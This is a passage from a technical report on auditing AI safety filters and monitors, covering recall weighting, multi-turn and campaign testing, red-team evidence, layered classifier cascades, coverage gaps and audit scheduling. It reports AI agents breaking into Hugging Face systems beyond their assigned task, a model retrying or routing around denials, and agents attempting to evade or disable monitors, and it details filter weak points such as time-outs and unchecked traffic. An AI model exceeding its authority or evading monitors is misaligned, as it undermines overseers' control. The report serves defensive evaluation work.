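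To weight the results properly, the auditor needs each type's share of all violating exchanges, but the logs show only its share of those the filter blocked. Types that the filter catches well are overrepresented among these. The auditor can correct for this by dividing the number of blocked violations of each type by the filter's recall on that type. The table uses invented figures and assumes that reviewers have found all 855 blocked violations and sorted them by type.

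| Type of case | Planted | Blocked | Recall | Real violations blocked | Estimated real violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request in one message | 120 | 115 | 95.8% | 480 | 501 |
| Violating text in an attached file | 90 | 78 | 86.7% | 130 | 150 |
| Purpose clear only over several messages | 90 | 63 | 70.0% | 245 | 350 |
| Total | 300 | 256 | 85.3% | 855 | 1,001 |

The weighted recall is 855 / 1,001, or 85.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 81% to 90%. An auditor who took the weights from the blocked violations would have reported 87.0%. The unweighted recall happens to be close to the weighted one here, but in a month when 30% of violations were of the first type, 10% of the second and 60% of the third, the same filter's recall would be only 79.4%, below its target.

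The calculation still assumes that the planted cases of each type are as hard to catch as the real ones. It also leaves out any type that the auditor didn't think of and the filter never blocks.

### Cases that unfold over a conversation

The third type in the table takes the most work to write and is the one most often left out of test sets. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends testing whole conversations because, in a sentence quoted by Ryan, "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes Anthropic's example of a conversation about a romance scam, in which the individual questions may seem harmless but together can reveal an intention to target vulnerable people.

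Anthropic is writing about models, but the point probably applies even more to some filters. A filter that scores each exchange separately can't detect a purpose that becomes clear only when five exchanges are read together. OpenAI reports that it has improved its safeguards' use of context from other conversations. Testing that claim requires cases that span several conversations in one account.

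Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of test give different results. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models with single messages and with longer conversations, and found that the models' ranking changed. They work for Cisco, which sells security products, so they have a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but others can check whether the ranking changes.

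A fixed script works badly for long cases, because the next line may make no sense after the model's reply. Anthropic instead has a second model play the user and respond to each reply. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) also uses simulated users who adapt their messages, but keeps the tests comparable by having them pursue the same objectives at set points in the conversation. To choose the model that plays the user, five experts rated the realism of several candidates without knowing which was which.

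The auditor also has to decide how long the conversations should be. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used 20 turns because most conversations in its pilot had stopped changing much by about 15. *CompanionSafe* (2026) generates its 1,300 dialogues again at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns), which shows whether failures become more common as conversations get longer. An auditor could do the same with a smaller set.

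The scoring rule matters as much as the length of the conversation. Kumari reports that Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. In some of its tests of long conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. A model that gave one bad reply in 20 would fail Anthropic's test and score 95% on OpenAI's.

The choice of rule can even determine whether longer conversations raise or lower a filter's measured recall. Suppose a conversation contains three violating exchanges and the filter has an independent 80% chance of catching each. It catches at least one in 99% of such conversations, but all three in only 51%. The operator in the worked example promised a recall per exchange, so the auditor should count each violating exchange and group exchanges by conversation when calculating the interval.

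### Recall per try and success per campaign

Average recall describes what happens to a typical violating exchange. A determined attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each try gets through with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

As with a single repeated prompt, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 tries. At the worked example's recall of 85.5%, an attacker who makes five tries would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. To limit that chance to 5% over 100 tries, the filter would have to catch about 99.95% of attempts.

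Real tries aren't independent, which can make a campaign less or more likely to succeed. Attackers differ in skill. If one attacker in ten gets through on 10% of tries and the rest never do, the average is still 1% per try, but only about 10% of 100-try campaigns succeed, instead of the 63% expected if tries were independent. Attackers also learn from each block. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises steadily to 3% by the hundredth try, about 87% of campaigns succeed (both figures calculated here). The operator may also ban the account partway through, and the attacker may open another one.

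Attempts made after a success are even less independent. Someone who has found a way past the filter can reuse it or share it, and the filter may then miss hundreds of exchanges that month for the same reason. So the auditor can't infer the filter's resistance to persistent attackers from its average recall, and has to measure it by running whole attack campaigns.

### The GPT-6 Astra robustness tests

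OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test in which attackers can probe the model, react to its answers and change strategy over several turns. The model succeeds against *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measures resistance to a whole campaign directly, without assuming that the attempts are independent.

OpenAI also used held-out attackers, which had no part in producing the model's training data. They generated half the prompts in each of the card's fixed test sets and carried out all the multi-turn attacks. A model trained against one attacker may learn that attacker's habits and still be weak against others, so held-out attackers are a fairer test. However, people at the same company built or selected them, and they may miss the same weaknesses as the attackers used in training.

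Comparisons with older models are less convincing. OpenAI says its fixed prompts came from attacker models told to break earlier GPT models, so it expected the earlier models to refuse less often. *Path to Astra* reports refusal rates on cyber jailbreak tests of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI assembled those tests in the same way, some of the gap comes from how it chose the prompts. An auditor who tests an updated filter on cases the old version missed will overestimate the improvement in the same way.

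Since OpenAI ran all these jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, they measure the model's resistance and not the filter's.

In another test in the card, this time with safeguards enabled, the security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% is compatible with a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt if the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, or 8.5% per attempt if attacks always succeed in some scenarios and never in others (calculated here). Readers can still use the 15-attempt figure as it stands to compare models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives results from Gray Swan's later tests, also over 15 attacks, that range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon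 to 94.3% for an Nvidia model.

A large fall in attack success can come from the model, the filter or both. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Since the model and the safeguards both changed, the figures don't show how much the safeguards contributed. If 0.2% is the rate per try, an attacker who makes 500 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

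SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why it helps to test a system both with and without its filters. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused the requests in one benchmark when its biology classifiers were off, while every version with production safeguards refused them all. Testing only the full system would have missed that the model itself no longer reliably refused, and testing only the model would have wrongly suggested that the product was unprotected. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

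### What red-team and bounty results can support

In red-teaming, an operator asks people to try to break its safeguards, and in a bounty programme it pays for each successful attack. One confirmed success is strong evidence that a person with that skill and access could get through that version of the filter, and it refutes a claim that nobody can. It doesn't show how common such successes are, because the attackers went looking for weak spots.

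When no attacker gets through, how much this shows depends on who tried and for how long. If ten independent campaigns all fail, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate of similar campaigns is about 26%. If thirty fail, it is about 10%. These bounds apply only to similar campaigns. In the tests of Constitutional Classifiers++, outside experts found universal attacks on a system that had withstood the bounty programme.

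Testers often have little time. SecureBio had access for less than three weeks, from 26 October to its final report on 13 November, and received updated versions partway through. A criminal group or a government has no such deadline. A clean result on one version also can't be assumed to hold for the next. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the new models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

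Pay affects what people look for and what they report. A bounty that rewards only broad attacks gives participants little reason to submit a narrow one, and an attacker who can sell a finding for more elsewhere may not submit it. A hired firm has a conflict of interest because it may want the operator's business again. NPR describes a lopsided relationship between AI companies and the outsiders who evaluate them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, set a good example by publishing their terms. They call their review "relatively lightweight", state that they relied solely on Anthropic's own report, and disclose that the company could have vetoed publication. They add that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change.

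A search may also find nothing because it covered the wrong records. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found all four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity. The known incidents worked like planted cases, so finding them is some reassurance that the scan could detect such events. But with only four cases, even a perfect result is consistent with a recall as low as about 40% (the lower limit of the two-sided exact 95% interval, calculated here). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the scan.

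A useful red-team report gives the number of testers and their experience, the hours they spent, their access, the payment rules, the exact version of the filter, and every campaign, successful or not.

### Replaying a past incident

Operators can also run a filter on the record of a real failure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its announcement *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident, but it does not describe the test method or report any figures.

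The claim is plausible. The task in ExploitGym is to write exploits, which OpenAI's production filters are supposed to block for ordinary users, so the filters might well have stopped the assigned task at the start, before any agent went beyond it. That would have prevented the incident, but it wouldn't show that the safeguards can detect an agent exceeding its authority during permitted security work. To test that, OpenAI would have to replay the incident with the settings that approved security customers get.

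A replay also can't show what the agents would have done after a block, because the recorded agents were never blocked. Agents that are blocked may look for another route. In a test that OpenAI ran without its system-level safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a denial in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying similar commands. In another test, where the obstacle was a warning or an access error, it looked for an alternative in 64% of runs. So a flag in a replay counts as prevention only if it comes before the damage and leads to an action that would have ended the attempt, which temporarily pausing one agent might not do.

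An auditor would ask which version and threshold OpenAI replayed, and whether anyone had adjusted either after seeing the incident. "At the time" suggests that nobody had, but a dated copy of the filter would settle the question. The auditor would also run the same version on harmless sessions of similar work to see how often it stops them. The incident is a single event with related causes, however many transcripts it produced, so success on it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would do on the next one.

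Simulated incidents can fill some of this gap, because the agents in them can react to a block. According to Kumari, OpenAI described in October 2026 how it tests its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors. It had already built a simulation from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which GPT-5.6 Sol targeted infrastructure outside its task in 56% of runs. OpenAI ran that test with its safeguards in observation-only mode. If it recorded the safeguards' output, it could publish how many of those attempts they flagged and how many flags came early enough to matter.

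## Measuring each stage of a layered filter

In the worked example, the filter caught 85.3% of the planted cases, but this result doesn't show why it missed the other 44. For each miss, the filter may never have run on the exchange, the first stage may not have escalated it, the second stage may have scored it too low, or the second stage may have judged it correctly but the block didn't take effect. These faults need different repairs, so the auditor has to find out how many misses each one caused.

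### Following an exchange through the system

The table gives a measure for each step an exchange passes through, with the result for the 300 planted cases.

| Step | Measure | Denominator | Log fields | Planted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share with a first-stage score | All exchanges in the service's request log | Exchange ID in both logs, filter version, error code | 300 of 300 |
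| First stage | Share escalated | Exchanges with a first-stage score | First-stage score and threshold | 285 of 300 (95%) |
| Second stage | Share flagged | Escalated exchanges | Second-stage score and threshold | 256 of 285 (89.8%) |
| Action | Share where the promised action took effect | Flagged exchanges | Action, its time, text already delivered | 256 of 256 |
| Human review | Share of verdicts that reviewers overturn | Flagged exchanges that reviewers read | Reviewer's decision and its time | None reviewed |

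To measure coverage, the auditor has to match the filter's log against the service's record of requests, which the filter doesn't write, and use that record for the denominator. The filter's log alone isn't enough because it has no entry for an exchange that never reached the filter. The filter also has to log the exchanges it passes. If it logs only its blocks, the auditor can't distinguish an exchange that scored low from one that was never scored.

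The operator should state what happens when a stage crashes or times out. If the exchange goes through unchecked, the failure counts against coverage. The failure may also be deliberate, because an attacker who discovers that very long prompts cause time-outs can send such prompts.

The same rows can describe all traffic or only violating traffic, with very different results. In the worked example's month, the first stage escalates 5.5% of all exchanges but 95% of the violating ones. Its precision of 0.17% would be very poor for a stage that blocked exchanges, but a false escalation only uses some computation and perhaps adds a short delay.

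Human review can lower recall if reviewers can release exchanges the filter blocked, because every violating exchange they release by mistake is a miss. The auditor can measure this by putting planted cases in the review queue. Reviewers' workload depends on the filter's precision. Reading the month's 5,000 blocks at five minutes each would take about 417 hours, most of it spent on wrongful blocks.

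The time a review takes also matters if the harm continues in the meantime. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor for misbehaviour by the company's own models during training and testing. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The activity could therefore continue for up to an hour after a detection that the log counts as a success, so an audit should report the delay alongside the detection rate.

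### Conditional and standalone recall

The second stage's 89.8% is its conditional recall, meaning the share it catches of the violating exchanges that the first stage escalated. Multiplying the two stages' figures gives the recall of the whole filter:

285/300 × 256/285 = 256/300 = 85.3%

The 285 cancels, so this is exact however the two stages' errors are related.

Suppose the auditor also runs the second stage by itself on all 300 cases, and it catches 264 of them. Its standalone recall is 88%. Multiplying 95% by 88% gives 83.6%, which is wrong. The multiplication would be valid if the second stage did equally well on the cases that the first stage escalated and the cases it let go, but it doesn't:

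| | Second stage catches | Second stage misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage escalates | 256 | 29 | 285 |
| First stage lets go | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 264 | 36 | 300 |

The second stage catches 89.8% of the escalated cases but only 8 of the 15 that were not escalated, or 53%. Cases that are hard for one stage tend to be hard for the other, perhaps because both learned from similar examples. If their errors were unrelated, a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests (calculated for this report, treating the cases as independent).

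An auditor who has only the two standalone figures for these cases can still put limits on the filter's recall. Recall is at most 88%, if the first stage escalates everything the second can catch, and at least 83% (249 of 300), if the second stage could have caught all 15 cases that the first did not escalate.

The full table also shows how much each repair could improve recall. The first stage lost 15 cases, but sending everything to the second stage would recover only 8 of them. Recall would rise to 88%, but the second stage would have to process about 18 times as much traffic and would probably block some additional legitimate exchanges. A perfect second stage would raise recall to 95% with no change to the first.

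Related errors help in a cascade, which blocks only when both stages fire, but they do harm when either layer can block an exchange alone, as with a model's refusal training and a filter behind it. If either stage in the example could block alone, the 7 cases (2.3%) that both miss would get through. Multiplying the two miss rates, 5% and 12%, predicts 0.6%. An operator who multiplies miss rates this way will usually overstate the protection that several layers provide.

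### Five ways to set up the test

| Design | What it identifies | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| End to end only | Recall of the whole filter | A loss in one stage can hide behind a gain in another |
| Every stage on one shared set | Recall, the stage that caused each miss, and how the errors overlap | Few cases are left for questions about first-stage misses |
| A separate set for each stage | Each stage's recall on its own set | The results can't be multiplied |
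| Shadow deployment | Escalation rate, flag rate and cost on real traffic | The flags don't show how many violations the filter missed |
| Switching one stage off | What that stage adds | The remaining stage may no longer work as it does in the pair |

The operator promised 80% recall for the whole filter, so an end-to-end test is enough to check that promise. This test is also the hardest to get wrong, because the auditor only needs to know whether each planted case got through.

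If the audit also has to explain the misses, one shared set is the best choice. Most of the data come from the live test's logs, which record what each stage did with each case. But the second stage never scores the cases the first lets through, so the operator has to run it offline on those 15, using the live version and threshold. With so few cases, the result will be imprecise. If the second stage catches 8, the exact 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 27% to 79%.

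Separate test sets suit developers, who can give each stage the cases that are hardest for it. An auditor can't combine the results, because they don't show how the second stage would perform on the cases that the first one escalates. Even the limits of 83% and 88% above assume that both stages were tested on the same cases.

When a stage is switched off for a test, the operator has to specify what replaces it. With the first stage off, everything goes to the second, but with the second off, the system could block every escalated exchange or none of them. The test should run on a copy of the system or apply only to the auditor's accounts, because otherwise customers would get a different filter from the one they were promised.

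### The cascades in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades. In the first, a small language model read all the traffic and escalated about 10% of it to a second model about three times its size. The researchers set the first model's threshold to escalate the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming. Although the first model was smaller, it accounted for about 77% of the computation because it read everything.

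In the production version, a probe became the first stage, so screening everything added almost no computation. This system used 3.5% of the extra computation that the older two-classifier system did, compared with 27.8% for the first cascade.

The production system doesn't divide neatly into two stages. For an escalated exchange, the final score is

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

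where each *z* is a raw score from before the sigmoid step. The probe first selects which exchanges the classifier sees and then carries more than half the weight in the verdict. An auditor who ran the classifier alone would be testing something that never makes a decision in production, and switching off the probe would change the second stage as well as the first.

The researchers had good reason to combine the scores. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, the probe's scores correlated less with those of the larger language-model classifier than the two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with that classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to report the result, which favours the combinations somewhat, although equal weights did nearly as well for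 this pair. They also found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. Since the probe contributes to the final score, the filter may block somewhat more of these requests too.

In the shadow deployment of December 2025, the system escalated about 5.5% of traffic and flagged 0.05%, so the second stage flagged about one escalated exchange in 110. These figures measure the second stage's workload and set an upper limit on the wrongful-block rate but, like any flag rate, provide no evidence about misses. A shadow deployment also leaves users' behaviour unchanged. In live use, a user who is refused may rephrase the request and trigger the filter again, so the live flag rate could differ even on similar traffic.

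A stage's flag rate when run alone can differ from the refusal rate of the cascade that contains it. Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage of their first cascade to flag 0.1% of WildChat when run alone, but in production the cascade refused 0.036% of queries. Some of the gap probably comes from differences between WildChat and Anthropic's traffic, which also affected the two systems without a cascade. But the second stage can only refuse what the first escalates, so the cascade would probably have refused less than the second stage alone on any traffic. The published figures don't separate these two causes. Separating them would require running the second stage alone on production traffic, or the whole cascade on WildChat.

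How much the production system reduced refusals depends on the baseline. The paper's abstract gives its refusal rate as 0.05%, and the text compares this with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the older design, a reduction of nearly 87%. But the new paper's own table gives 0.073% for its implementation of the older design, which makes the reduction about a third. The same table lists 0.038% for the exchange classifier and 0.036% for the first cascade, so the production system refused a larger share of queries than either. Its clearest advantage over those two is that it uses less compute. An auditor comparing designs should ask for their rates on the same traffic over the same period, because a comparison with an older study also reflects whatever else has changed since.

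A filter that reads replies as they stream can also catch a violation too late. If it stops a 2,000-token reply at token 1,900, the attacker may already have everything they wanted. In tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues judged whether the complete reply was harmful, but counted the attack as stopped if the classifier fired at any point. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

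The same rule could determine whether the filter passes the audit in the worked example. If 20 of the 256 blocks took effect only after the user had received the forbidden content, counting those cases as misses would reduce recall to 236 of 300, or 78.7%, below the promised 80%. The auditor should save the text that reached the test account and have graders judge that text, rather than the full reply or the presence of a flag.

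### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

OpenAI has published recall figures for the separate tiers of two filters. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers the biology filter. Like GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, this filter uses a fast topical classifier to escalate relevant content, in this case biology, to a reasoning model that judges it. OpenAI later built a cybersecurity filter with the same design and reported figures for it in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

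| Filter and tier | Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, topical classifier | Biology-related and other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Biology, reasoning monitor | Earlier misses and borderline cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Cyber, topical classifier | Material resembling production traffic, with synthetic labels | Above 90% | Not given |
| Cyber, reasoning monitor on prompts | Earlier misses and borderline cases, with expert labels | 77.8% | 37.1% |
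| Cyber, reasoning monitor on replies | The same kinds of case | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The biology filter's recall on real traffic could be well above or below 80%, which is roughly the product of the 96.0% and 83.8% measured for its two stages. The 96.0% is the share of all biology content that the topical classifier recognises, and most biology content is legitimate. The classifier might do better on violations, which often name pathogens and laboratory methods, or worse if attackers disguise the subject. The 83.8% comes from a test set that OpenAI deliberately made difficult, partly by including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

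OpenAI chose the cyber classifier's threshold to reach at least 90% recall on its test data, so the 90% is a design target. An auditor would want to check it on new data labeled by people.

OpenAI didn't retest the biology monitors for GPT-5 because it had already tested the same ones for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. But the replies they screened now came from a different model. If GPT-5 phrased harmful answers differently, the monitors' recall could have changed, and an end-to-end test with GPT-5 would have detected this.

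The GPT-5 card also reports how the monitor performs after the model has failed. Attackers on Gray Swan's platform submitted 277 successful jailbreaks, which fell into six types. OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each type and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two were grading mistakes, so the monitor would have blocked every genuine jailbreak in the sample.

The Gray Swan result is a conditional recall, which makes it more useful than the standalone figure for judging the layers together. The card reports that the model alone gave safe replies to 92.1% of a set of difficult red-team prompts. Multiplying its 7.9% failure rate by the monitor's 16.2% miss rate would suggest that 1.3% of such prompts get through, but the two figures come from different sets, and the errors may be related. The Gray Swan result avoids both problems because the monitor judged the replies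 on which the model had failed. However, the sample is small. If the monitor either catches or misses all ten examples of a type, there are only six independent results, and the exact 95% interval for six out of six extends down to 54% (calculated here). The British testing institute AISI also found one jailbreak that evaded every layer, which OpenAI said it was patching.

Red-teamers looking for gaps in the cyber monitor filed 279 reports, and experts confirmed 132 of them (47%) as misses. That percentage is the share of reports that were right, not the monitor's miss rate. Calculating the miss rate would also require the number of violating attempts the monitor caught during the same campaign. The testers worked 2,151 hours, or about 16 per confirmed miss, which gives some idea of the effort involved.

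Precision was low on the difficult cyber set, where about three in four flags on replies were wrong. OpenAI lists this as a remaining risk because false alarms add to the reviewers' queue and can delay the discovery of real attackers. A tier that catches more violations can therefore slow the human review that follows it.

The same verdict can also lead to different actions. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI moved some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI then stopped doing this for cyber use and let its classifiers block individual high-risk messages, but only where an agreement prevented it from storing data and the user hadn't joined its programme for verified security work. Where it did store data, it relied on monitoring and later action against malicious accounts.

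This greatly affects recall if the specification requires violations to be blocked. Suppose 60% of violating exchanges occur where a flag leads only to later enforcement. A monitor that flags 85.5% of violations everywhere would then block about 34% of them. Auditing is also harder, because the traffic subject to blocking has no stored text to sample. The auditor can still use planted cases there, since the auditor keeps a copy of what the test accounts sent and received.

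The GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cards describe the same two tiers but give no recall for either in their sections on cyber safeguards. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that its final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external red-teaming. This shows that the company fixed known failures, but new attacks would have been a harder test. AISI had developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and OpenAI then made several changes. AISI couldn't check whether the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. An auditor can guard against this by first sending a few cases with known results through the system and confirming that every stage logs the version and threshold the operator says it is using.

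### Filters that see only part of the traffic

A filter can't block what it doesn't check, so recall can't exceed the share of violating exchanges on which it runs:

recall = coverage of violating exchanges × recall on the covered ones

If the filter in the worked example blocks 85.5% of the violations it checks, it must check at least 93.6% of all violations to meet its specification.

Operators usually know what share of all traffic their filter covers, but this can overstate the share of violations it covers. Suppose the filter doesn't run on the API, which carries 10% of a service's exchanges but 40% of the violating ones. The operator could truthfully report 90% coverage, while recall would be at most 60%, and about 51% with this filter. Attackers have reason to look for the unprotected route, so a coverage gap may attract violations even if it contained few at first.

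A claim of full coverage should also specify which traffic it covers. OpenAI says its biology safeguards cover 100% of production traffic for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. GPT-5 also included faster models that the claim doesn't mention, so the figure doesn't describe all GPT-5 traffic. The same system card reports "system reliability" above 99.9% for both tiers but doesn't define the term beside the figures. If it means the share of requests on which the monitor returned a verdict, up to 10,000 of every 10 million exchanges could have received none.

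Gaps in coverage can go unnoticed until something goes wrong. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had not previously monitored its own models during all training and inference that used tools, concentrating instead on the work it considered riskiest. It then required monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of its more capable models. By September, according to OpenAI, it also monitored all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra for outside customers. These systems look for misbehaviour by the model, but a content filter can have the same kind of gap.

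Checking every exchange is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it checks. An operator might save money by checking a random sample of traffic, but a filter that ran on 10% of exchanges would block at most 10% of violations, however accurate it was. Sampling might still be enough to identify repeat offenders. If that filter catches 85.5% of the violations it checks, an account with 50 violating exchanges has about a 99% chance of being flagged at least once (calculated here, assuming independent results). Sampling could therefore meet a specification that promises to detect abusive accounts, but not one that promises to block violating exchanges.

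A filter can also save compute by checking a reply only every so many tokens, as Cunningham and colleagues do with their batches. If it checks after every 200 tokens and has no final check, it never reads a 150-token reply and misses the last 190 tokens of a 390-token reply. If the text streams straight to the user, even a correct verdict can come almost 200 tokens late.

A probe that scores only every 100th token has a 60% chance of scoring none of the tokens in a 40-token passage at a random position. It may still catch the passage, because the model's activations at later tokens carry information about earlier ones. How much they carry is hard to predict, so the auditor should test this by planting a short violating passage at the start, in the middle and at the very end of replies of different lengths.

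## How often to sample, and what changes between samples

The worked example used 300 planted cases to measure the filter's recall over one month. That result will go out of date because the operator keeps changing the system and users keep changing what they ask. How often the auditor should measure again depends on what can change and how quickly.

### What can change

Traffic usually changes gradually. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on one month of jailbreak prompts from early 2023 and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The timing of the attacks was partly simulated, because the researchers drew many of them from archived copies of a jailbreak-sharing website, favouring those with the most votes on each date. In a comparison at a false positive rate of 0.1%, retraining the detector weekly on its own verdicts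 cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. The researchers warn that this method fails against completely new attacks. Weekly retraining also means that the operator runs a different filter each week.

If the filter is a probe, an update to the protected model can break it immediately, because the probe was trained on the old model's activations. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They then froze the classifier and simulated a model update by adding random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. The chance that a toxic comment scored higher than a harmless one fell from 85% to about 50%, no better than random guessing. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but the classifier's average confidence fell only from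 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Confidence depends on how far an embedding lies from the classifier's boundary, and noise can move an embedding across the boundary without leaving it any closer.

The study is weaker evidence on how small an update could cause this. Its random-noise formula adds values with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, which rotates an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees (calculated here), although the researchers describe the damaging noise as a rotation of about 1 degree. They used one random seed, and they list the size of the shift in real updates as unknown. Still, they sensibly advise treating such a classifier as specific to one model version and testing it on labelled data at every update.

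The filter can change too. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that fine-tuning guard models on harmless data from a specialist field can destroy their ability to recognise harm. One model, Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of harmful inputs to refusing none, and all its outputs became ambiguous. The auditor should ask what happens to an exchange when the filter's output is ambiguous, as with a crash or a time-out.

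The operator can move the threshold without changing the classifier's version number, so the auditor needs a record of both. A new policy clause can lower recall without any technical change. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added a clause that makes an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers not trained on the clause had recall about 12 points lower on it than on the clauses they had learned.

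Some outages are easy to find in the logs. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a January 2024 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user shows an API response whose filter field contains an error and the message "The contents are not filtered". Other failures look like ordinary verdicts. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested language models that reason before they give a safety score. If the operator sets the output limit too low, these models run out of tokens before they give the score, and the software may record the empty reply as a default value. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each.

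The limit also affected harmful inputs more. OpenAI's o3 needed 46 tokens to score half of a set of simple harmless prompts, but 117 to score half of a set of harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix. The prompts also differed in length, so the cause isn't clear. But at a limit of 80 tokens, a daily check with harmless prompts would mostly succeed while the filter failed on most of the attacks.

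### How a schedule can mislead

Suppose a faulty release stops the filter in the worked example from blocking anything for two days of a 30-day month. Recall is 85.5% on the other 28 days. If violations arrive evenly across the month, recall for the whole month is 79.8%, just below the promised 80%.

An auditor who sends all the planted cases on one random day has a 6.7% chance (2 in 30) of choosing a day when the filter is down. Measured recall will be 0% if the filter is down that day and about 85.5% if it is running. The average over many audits is 79.8%, but no single audit would produce that figure, and 93% of audits would miss the failure. Sending more cases on the chosen day wouldn't help, because the confidence interval would still apply only to that day.

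Testing on one random day a week raises the chance of testing during the failure to 29% (2 in 7, if both bad days fall in the same week). Daily sampling, which Pinterest uses for its own measurements, always covers the failure, but each day's sample may be too small to reveal it. The 300 planted cases come to ten a day, which is plenty to detect a filter that blocks nothing, but not enough to reliably detect a partial failure. If the auditor set an alarm for four or more misses out of ten, it would go off on about 4.5% of normal days and on only 35% of days when recall had fallen to 70% (calculated here).

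The schedule matters most for planted cases, because the auditor has to send them while the fault is present. The auditor can sample blocked exchanges from any day of the month afterwards, using the stored logs. The logs also record how many exchanges the filter blocked each day, about 167 in the worked example. A day with no blocks would be obvious, but a fall in recall to 70% would be hard to notice from the daily total. The filter would block only about five fewer violating exchanges a day, and the total varies by about 13 either way through chance.

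Operators can prepare for audits on a fixed schedule. An operator that expects an audit on the first Monday of each month could lower the filter's threshold that day, so that it catches more, and raise it again on Tuesday. Even an honest operator may postpone risky releases until after the audit. The auditor should therefore choose days and hours at random without announcing them. If the auditor draws the dates before the month begins and leaves a sealed copy with a third party, the operator can later verify that the auditor didn't pick days when the filter was known to be failing.

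Testing only on random dates would often leave a new release untested for days, so the auditor should also run the same planted cases just before and after every change to the model, filter, threshold or policy. The operator has to report these changes, and the auditor can check the operator's list against the version numbers and thresholds in the logs. Random tests are still needed because traffic drifts without any release and some faults have no announced cause. The auditor should exclude the results of tests around changes from the monthly average, or give them less weight, because they overrepresent those days.

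### Twenty planted cases a day

Daily checks work better with violations that the filter normally catches, because ordinary misses then cause fewer false alarms. In the worked example, the filter caught about 96% of open requests made in a single message. Suppose the auditor plants 20 such requests every day, the filter normally catches 95% of them, and a fault lowers that to 80%. The table shows how different alarm rules would perform, assuming the requests are independent (calculated here).

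| Cases a day | Misses that trigger an alarm | Chance of catching the fall on a given day | False alarms on normal days | Chance of a false alarm in 30 normal days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 79% | 7.5% | 91% |
| 20 | 4 | 59% | 1.6% | 38% |
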